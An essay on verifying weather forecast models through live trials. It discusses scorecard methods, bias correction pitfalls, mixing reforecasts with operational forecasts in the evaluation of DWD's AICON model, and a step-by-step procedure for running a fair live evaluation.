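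The dynamical.org scorecard compares forecasts at the nearest grid point with temperature and hourly rain measurements from automatic stations at US airports, for lead times up to ten days, according to the early 2026 version of *Scorecard Observation Data*. It fills temperature gaps of up to two hours by linear interpolation, which should do little harm because the gaps are so short, and leaves gaps in the rain data empty.

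The scores are averages over the last 90 or 180 days. Neither window covers a whole year, so a ranking can change with the seasons even if no model has changed. A window can also mix forecasts from before and after a model upgrade. ECMWF upgraded its model on 12 May 2026, so a 180-day window that included its forecasts would have contained both versions until early November.

Three details in *How Metrics Are Computed* affect comparisons between models:

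- The CRPS uses the ordinary ensemble formula, so an ensemble of 50 members scores about 1.3% better than an equally good one of 30.
- The rain scores leave out a case when the forecast or the observation is missing. If one model lacks a run, the others still keep that case, so a user has to match the cases to get a common sample.
- For temperature, the scorecard offers a second set of scores that subtracts each model's mean error at the station over 180 days.

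The bias correction is meant to remove the difference between a grid box and a point, but the mean error it uses also contains the model's own bias. A model that is 2 °C too cold at a station therefore gains far more from the correction than an unbiased one, although the documentation says that the correction cannot systematically favour any type of model. If the 180 days are the same as those being scored, the correction also uses readings that a forecaster would not have had. An evaluator could avoid this by calculating the correction from the preceding 180 days.

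### The costs of a live record

The most obvious drawback of live scoring is that a full year of scores takes a year to collect, and by then the developers may have replaced the model. ECMWF asks competitors to make only minimal changes within a 13-week period and lets them revise their models between periods. This is a reasonable compromise, but each period yields 13 forecasts per model and lead time, all from one part of the year.

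The reference data may also arrive late. In the 2026 trial, Rasp and colleagues could not use the satellite rain product from their 2024 test, because its final version ended in September 2025. Waiting for corrected observations delays the results, but scores based on the first values may need to be revised.

Organizations that score forecasts for many years sometimes have to change their methods too. ForecastWatch, a commercial forecast scorer, replaced estimated station heights with true ones for some of the models it follows. It did not recalculate earlier scores, so measured accuracy at the affected mountain stations shifts on the day of the change. A reader who sees only the curve could mistake this shift for an improvement or a fault in the forecasts. ForecastWatch tells users to rely on the later scores. A better solution is to keep the original forecasts and readings, recalculate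 the whole record, and publish both versions.

The same company found that it had been labelling some excluded days as observation gaps when no one had recorded why they were excluded. It now labels them "reason not recorded".

### Joining reforecasts to live forecasts

An evaluator can lengthen a short live record by adding reforecasts, which are forecasts for earlier dates made afterwards with the same model. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) does this for the German weather service's global machine-learning model, which began running routinely on 2 September 2025 and became fully operational on 2 March 2026. The evaluation year combines reforecasts from March to September 2025 with operational forecasts up to February 2026. The evaluation uses the 00 UTC runs, with lead times up to 180 hours.

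AICON starts from the analysis of ICON, the service's physics-based model. Göcke and colleagues compare AICON's forecasts with ICON forecasts at the same 13 km resolution, scoring both against observations from surface stations and weather balloons. AICON issues one value per variable, so all the scores are deterministic, and the paper reports mainly RMSE. The results therefore do not measure calibration or the quality of stated probabilities.

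In the first days of the forecast, AICON had a lower RMSE than ICON for most surface variables. The gain was larger and lasted longer in summer than in winter. AICON's forecasts of surface pressure were worse than ICON's beyond about the second day, and its forecasts of the height of pressure levels were also significantly worse, especially in winter.

The seasonal difference is hard to interpret because all the forecasts for June to August 2025 are reforecasts and all those for December to February are live. AICON may be better in summer, or the reforecasts may have had an advantage that the live forecasts lacked. To find out, the evaluators could rerun the winter as reforecasts and compare the scores with the live ones. They could also score the operational forecasts for summer 2026, if they allow for any changes to the two models since.

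The reforecast half needs all the checks of a retrospective test, including whether the training data ended before March 2025. Göcke and colleagues used June 2025 forecasts from a coarser version to decide how to train the final model, and the summer evaluation also includes June 2025. This overlap probably did not inflate the scores, because they chose the option that preserves small-scale detail over the one that usually lowers the RMSE.

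Schloer and colleagues tested their model on both past years and live forecasts. They kept 2007 to 2011 out of training because forecasts several weeks ahead depend on rare events, such as sudden warmings of the stratosphere, and a single year contains too few of them. They then entered the version trained only on ERA5 in the AI Weather Quest from August 2025 to February 2026, where it scored slightly better than ECMWF's physics-based model at both lead times.

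The five retrospective years give a larger sample, and the live half-year tests the model in the present climate on weather that came after its training. Schloer and colleagues report the two results separately, which is safer because pooling them can hide a failure in the shorter live period.

### A procedure for a live trial

1. **Write the plan.** Before the first forecast, fix the stations, variables, lead times, scores, reference forecast and treatment of gaps, as well as the start and end dates. Publish the plan or deposit it with someone outside the project.
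2. **Freeze the model.** Store the weights together with the code for preparing inputs and correcting outputs. The German weather service packages AICON and all its software in a container, which keeps later software updates from changing the forecasts. If a correction refits itself every day, freeze the rule for refitting it.
3. **Archive every forecast.** Save all the ensemble members or the full distribution, with the time at which the forecast became available. A later rerun is not a perfect substitute. AICON, for example, does not reproduce its forecasts bit for bit, because the computing cost would be too high.
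4. **Make the time stamps verifiable.** Publish the forecasts before the valid time, or publish a checksum, a short code computed from each file that changes if anyone alters the file. A company can in this way prove when it made a forecast without revealing it.
5. **Log outages.** Record late inputs, failed runs, fallback forecasts and missing readings, each with its cause. Do not replace a failed run with one made afterwards.
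6. **Set a date for the observations.** For example, score each month 30 days after it ends, and keep both the first and the corrected readings. If later corrections change the result, publish a new version of the scores and leave the old one accessible.
7. **Continue to the planned end.** Suppose an evaluator tests two equally good models after each tenth of the trial and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level. The chance of finding a false difference is then about 19%.

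If the model has to change during the trial, the old version should keep running alongside the new one where computing time allows, so that both forecast the same weather.

Once the trial is over, the evaluator can forecast the same dates again with the retrospective method used for earlier years, and compare the scores with those of the archived forecasts. If the retrospective forecasts do better, they probably used information that was not available at the time, such as a late station report or a corrected analysis. The size of the difference gives a rough idea of how much to distrust the scores for the earlier years.
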